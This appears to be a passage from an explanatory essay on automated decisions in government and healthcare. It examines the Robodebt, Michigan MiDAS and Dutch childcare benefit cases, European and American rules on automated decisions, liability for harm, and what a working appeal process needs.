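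Role reversal works surprisingly well here when applied to the people who write the rule for ranking liver patients, because any of them could need a liver one day. They should debate the rule in public and revise it when it produces results they cannot defend. An accurate tool should then rank patients by that rule, with exceptions only for medical facts that the score leaves out and an independent panel has checked. School places and social housing raise similar questions, since an exception for one applicant takes a place or a home from another.

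### A tax credit with an income limit

If a tax credit stops at an income of $60,000, a family that earns $60,010 does not qualify, even if the extra money came from one shift and one of the children is ill. The most sympathetic official would have to refuse the credit, just as a program would, because the law makes only income relevant. As Huq points out, when the law fixes the relevant facts in advance, new reasons cannot change the result. An official who quietly ignored the limit would be using a power that the legislature had withheld, and might use it only for families they liked.

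None of the arguments for having a person decide applies here, provided the income figure is right and the law clearly defines income. The family's real complaint is about the limit. Legislators could address it by reducing the credit gradually as income rises, and the agency could help by reporting how many families just miss out. Routine licence renewals and age limits for pensions are similar.

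### A defendant who would prefer the algorithm

Suppose a 22-year-old in Harris County is assigned a magistrate known to be hard on young defendants. He asks the court to let a published risk score decide his bail instead. Whether the court should agree depends on whom the human judge is there to protect.

If the purpose of having a person decide is to give the subject of the decision individual attention, a hearing or a chance of mercy, he should be able to give it up. It would be odd to force a protection on someone who reasonably expects it to harm him. But role reversal and the development of the law concern the whole community, so he cannot waive them alone. Similarly, a defendant in an American federal court may give up a jury trial only if the prosecutor and the judge both agree.

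Letting defendants choose between a judge and a tool would also change how many people the court releases. Suppose the judge and the tool would each release 70 of 100 defendants, but only 60 of these are the same people. If every defendant can predict which would release them and chooses accordingly, 80 will go free. The court might welcome the increase, but it would have changed its bail policy without deciding to. It could avoid this by making defendants choose before they know the score or the judge, although they could still calculate a simple published score themselves.

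The public has a fairly weak interest in having a human judge make a bail decision that takes a few minutes and mainly concerns whether someone will return to court. If the tool has proved more accurate locally, the court should seriously consider the young man's request. It should refuse the same request at his trial, where the community is deciding whether to condemn him.

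## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and naming who is responsible

However accurate a tool is, a person who loses money because of its output needs to find out why, and needs somebody who can correct a mistake. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands failed to meet either need in the 2010s, and official investigations later explained how. Two of the three tools did little more than divide one number by another and apply fixed rules.

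### Robodebt's false debts

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office also had figures from employers, but often only a yearly total. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures and asked people to explain any difference. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had named.

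Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no earnings. Her income for the year is $26,000, which the program spreads over 26 fortnights as $1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The program calculates that she should have received only $200 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $5,200, which a 10% penalty raises to $5,720, even though she owes nothing.

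The department had compared these records for years, but only to decide which files to check. Staff examined about 20,000 files a year, spoke to the people concerned and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt removed that check to save money. The royal commission, a public inquiry, found that the department was sending 20,000 notices a week soon after September 2016 (overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through its online system.

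Other human checks existed but did not stop the scheme. In 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. Members of an appeals tribunal later cancelled individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept using averaging on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the commission's finding that this protected the government from bad publicity.

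The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists about A$112 million in compensation paid in 2022 and a further A$475 million that a court approved on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the A$475 million, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). Those who choose an individual assessment will not start receiving payments until mid-2028, almost 12 years after the first mass mailings.

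The government's lawyers pointed out in 2014 that a yearly total does not reveal fortnightly earnings, but the department ignored their advice. Better software would therefore not have helped, even though a current language model could easily explain the same point.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar averaging error and treated the result as evidence of dishonesty. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, checked claimants' records against employers' records and could issue a finding of fraud by itself.

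In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the claimants said MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over each three-month quarter. For example, a man who earned $6,500 in five weeks and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks. The system then sent a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether the worker had intentionally given false information. If the worker answered yes, or didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud. The agency could demand the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a $1,000 overpayment could become a $5,000 bill.

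An early review concluded that 93% of 22,427 computer-made fraud findings were wrong. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes the final review, which covered all the findings that people had not appealed.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
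| The computer, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, the agency reversed about 70% of these findings. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS could detect a mismatch, but a missed questionnaire was not evidence of intent. Judging intent required someone to ask the claimant what had happened, which nobody did in most cases.

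Bringing in investigators was not enough, since the agency still reversed 44% of the findings they handled. We can't tell how much the investigators improved the results, because the computer may have sent them different kinds of cases. The claimants alleged that the staff who made the final decisions after August 2015 used no more discretion than the program had.

The agency agreed to refund more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, but only some qualified for a share. Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based only on mismatches that a computer has identified.

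### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From April 2013 to November 2019, a risk model in the Netherlands scored applications for rent and childcare benefits each month, and officials reviewed every application it selected as most likely to contain errors. An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them.

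The score still had one immediate effect, because the benefits office delayed payment until an official had dealt with the case (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2023). The model most often selected single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality, according to a letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

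Officials then applied very harsh rules. A parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole benefit. If she had received €12,000 and could not account for €300, the office might demand all €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so a parent could get no help even from a sympathetic official or, on appeal, from a judge.

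In the 2024 study's sample of 600 childcare applications that the model had selected, officials wrote to 448 people for information. They got no reply or an incomplete one from 221, but sent only 71 of them a reminder. When they sent no reminder, they went straight to cutting or stopping the benefit. They sent reminders even less often in cases selected for high benefit payments rather than by the model, with 14 reminders for 197 missing or incomplete replies.

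The study found no sign that staff treated people more harshly because the model had picked them. However, the benefits office's own staff collected the data, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefits also turned out to be unsuitable. Nor does the finding show that the model is fair, because if officials are equally harsh with everyone they check, a model that selects more foreign nationals will expose more of them to harsh treatment.

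Only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected are recognised victims of the wider affair, so removing the model would not have prevented most of the harm. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one family whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 with penalties, and whose two daughters went into care. A parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of government in *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024). By the end of 2025, officials had assessed more than 69,000 compensation claims. Recognised victims received an average of €40,400, according to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

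### When a score counts as a decision in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A public agency usually relies on a specific law, so a person's rights depend on the safeguards in that law.

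Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by asking an employee to approve each score. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision and that the score was not one. But the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. A German court had found that banks almost always refused applicants with a low score. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

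The ruling does not define "strongly" as a percentage, so courts must look at what users of the score do. In Poland's job centres, where clerks almost never changed the computer's result, a court applying the SCHUFA ruling would probably treat that result as the decision. The Dutch risk model is a harder case. Officials checked each application against the law and left the benefit unchanged or increased it in about a third of cases, which suggests the score did not determine the outcome. But it did determine whose payment was delayed, and that delay could itself be a significant effect for a parent who needs the money to pay a nursery.

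Dutch legislators assumed that selecting cases for checking does not always count as profiling or automated decision-making, and so does not always need its own legal basis. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* re-examines that assumption. Any agency that uses software only to choose whom to investigate faces the same question.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice decided a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a list of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal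 data, such as a higher income or a longer period at the same address, would have changed the result.

A company can still claim that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. It must then show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority.

### The EU's AI Act and Britain's new rules

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess people for public benefits, credit, jobs or university places. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits and override them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to staff with the necessary skill, training and authority, and tell people when a high-risk system helps decide their case. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the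 system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a person made the final decision.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public agencies generally have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so its start date is debatable. But it will probably have little effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them were also postponed.

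The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt in any case. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's description of Robodebt as a rigid system of business rules. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple. A government that regulates only "AI" may leave out the kind of program that has done the most documented harm to people on benefits.

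The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22. Its provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they tell the person affected about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity.

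The British law also treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply when an employee approves every result without reading the file. But the law now relies mainly on people challenging mistakes afterwards, and few people do. In the Dutch records, officials cut or stopped the benefit in roughly 56,000 to 65,000 cases, and people filed 334 court appeals and 3,700 objections, or about one objection for every 16 cases.

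### American rules for doctors and insurers

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it does have rules for particular kinds of decision. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, issued new guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To qualify, software must

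- not analyse medical images or signals, such as a mammogram or a heart trace
- work with medical information such as patient records and treatment guidelines
- support a health professional, not a patient, in making a decision
- let the professional review the basis of its advice independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Mammography software does not meet the first condition. A program that checks a treatment plan against the patient's notes could meet all four if it shows the doctor the guideline and the facts it used. The FDA had earlier expected exempt software to offer several options. Under its 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

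The last condition matters most for human judgement, but it covers only what the software allows a doctor to do. A doctor may have no time to read the explanation, and a language model's explanation may omit what caused the recommendation. Software can therefore qualify for the exemption without any trial showing that doctors notice its mistakes.

For insurers, several states restrict how software can be used to refuse treatment.

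| State | Main rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only a qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary | January 2025 |
| Texas | An automated system may not make a refusal, even in part | September 2025 |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal | January 2026 |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each refusal individually and use independent judgement | July 2026 |

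California also forbids a tool from relying only on group data, so the tool must consider the patient's own medical history. All four laws still allow software to approve treatment. Treating approvals and refusals differently is reasonable, because a wrong refusal can harm the patient's health, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

A rule against using AI as the "sole" basis for a decision could still allow a doctor to sign whatever the software suggests. Arizona's wording is stronger, but to enforce it, a regulator would need records of how long each review took and how often doctors disagreed with the software. None of these laws covers every patient, because federal law generally exempts plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance rules, and those plans cover most Americans with insurance through work.

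### Who pays for the harm

The Michigan claimants sued the software companies FAST and SAS, the consulting firm CSG, which oversaw the project, and individual agency staff. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the claims against SAS for lack of jurisdiction. It found that the claimants' injuries were "fairly traceable" to the work of FAST and CSG. That was enough to bring a case, but the court had not yet decided whether the companies had legally caused the harm. Agency supervisors won in 2023 because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The state paid the $20 million after Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in a separate case that claimants could recover damages from the state.

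Making the buyer pay is a sensible starting point for public decisions, because the agency chooses what counts as fraud, what happens when someone does not reply and how many staff check the results. It also holds the records needed to find and repay everyone affected. But the developer should be responsible for faults that a careful buyer could not have discovered, such as a misleading accuracy figure or an update that changes the results without warning.

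The EU is moving some of this burden to developers. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link too difficult to prove, a court can presume it. The developer also can't reduce its liability to the victim just because somebody else, such as a doctor, contributed to the harm. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss, so it would help a patient hurt by faulty diagnostic software far more than a woman with a false debt.

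Courts generally judge professionals by what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. Whether a professional followed or ignored a tool's advice does not by itself decide whether they were negligent. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge imaginary cases in which a doctor's treatment had harmed a patient. Participants blamed doctors least when the doctors had accepted an AI system's advice to give standard treatment. When the system recommended unusual treatment, doctors who rejected its advice were not clearly blamed less than those who accepted it.

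A later experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) suggests that a doctor may risk more blame by disagreeing with an AI system than by agreeing with it. People judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. About half sided with the patient when an AI system had missed it too, but nearly three-quarters did when the system had found it. Participants read short written cases and did not sit through real trials with expert witnesses. Still, fear of blame could lead a radiologist to agree with a system that looks wrong. As tools improve, courts may also come to see a doctor's refusal to use one as careless.

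In a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. She named the problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A clerk who has less than a minute per file and whose signature appears on every refusal is in this position.

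Before blaming the clerk, an investigator should ask whether the clerk could have known that the recommendation was wrong, had time to check it and had the power to change it. If any answer is no, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the workload or wrote the procedure. If all three answers are yes, the tool's recommendation does little to excuse the clerk.

Robodebt shows that senior people can be hard to hold responsible too. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people referred by the royal commission. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015 one misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet, and in 2017 the other misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. NACC did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions during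 its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. An agency can make responsibility easier to trace by recording, before a tool goes into use, who approved its legal basis, threshold and testing, and who has the power to switch it off.

### An appeal that works

Even with good laws, a person needs a way to get a particular decision changed. A working appeal has five parts.

1. *Notice that reaches the person before the money stops.* In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department wrote to old addresses and online accounts that people no longer checked, and deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters. If someone does not reply, the agency should try another way to reach them and should not treat silence as an admission.

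2. *The facts used, with their source and dates.* The woman with the false debt needed a sentence such as "Your employer reported $26,000 for the full year, and we assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight." She could have spotted the mistake at once. The agency should also have to prove the debt. Robodebt asked people for payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

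3. *Reasons that the person can answer.* The notice should give the rule, explain how it applied to the facts and say what would have changed the result. Robodebt's debt notices did not explain the calculation at all. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended plain-language explanations for the public and access to the underlying rules for independent experts, who can find errors that no single claimant would notice.

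4. *A reviewer who can change the result.* This should be somebody who did not make the original decision, who can accept new evidence and who can pause debt collection in the meantime. The reviewer also needs the power to extend a deadline. Michigan claimants had 30 days to appeal, and they alleged that staff turned people away for being late even when the notice had never reached them. Appeals can correct a lot of mistakes when people do get a hearing. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them.

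5. *Repair for everyone affected by the same error.* A program repeats its mistakes, so a successful appeal should lead the agency to search for similar cases, correct them and repay people who never complained. To do this it must keep each case's data and a record of which version of the program processed it. The royal commission also recommended that the tribunal publish important rulings and that senior officials see them. If Australia's department had searched its files after the first tribunal rulings against averaging in 2017, it could have stopped creating false debts more than two years earlier.
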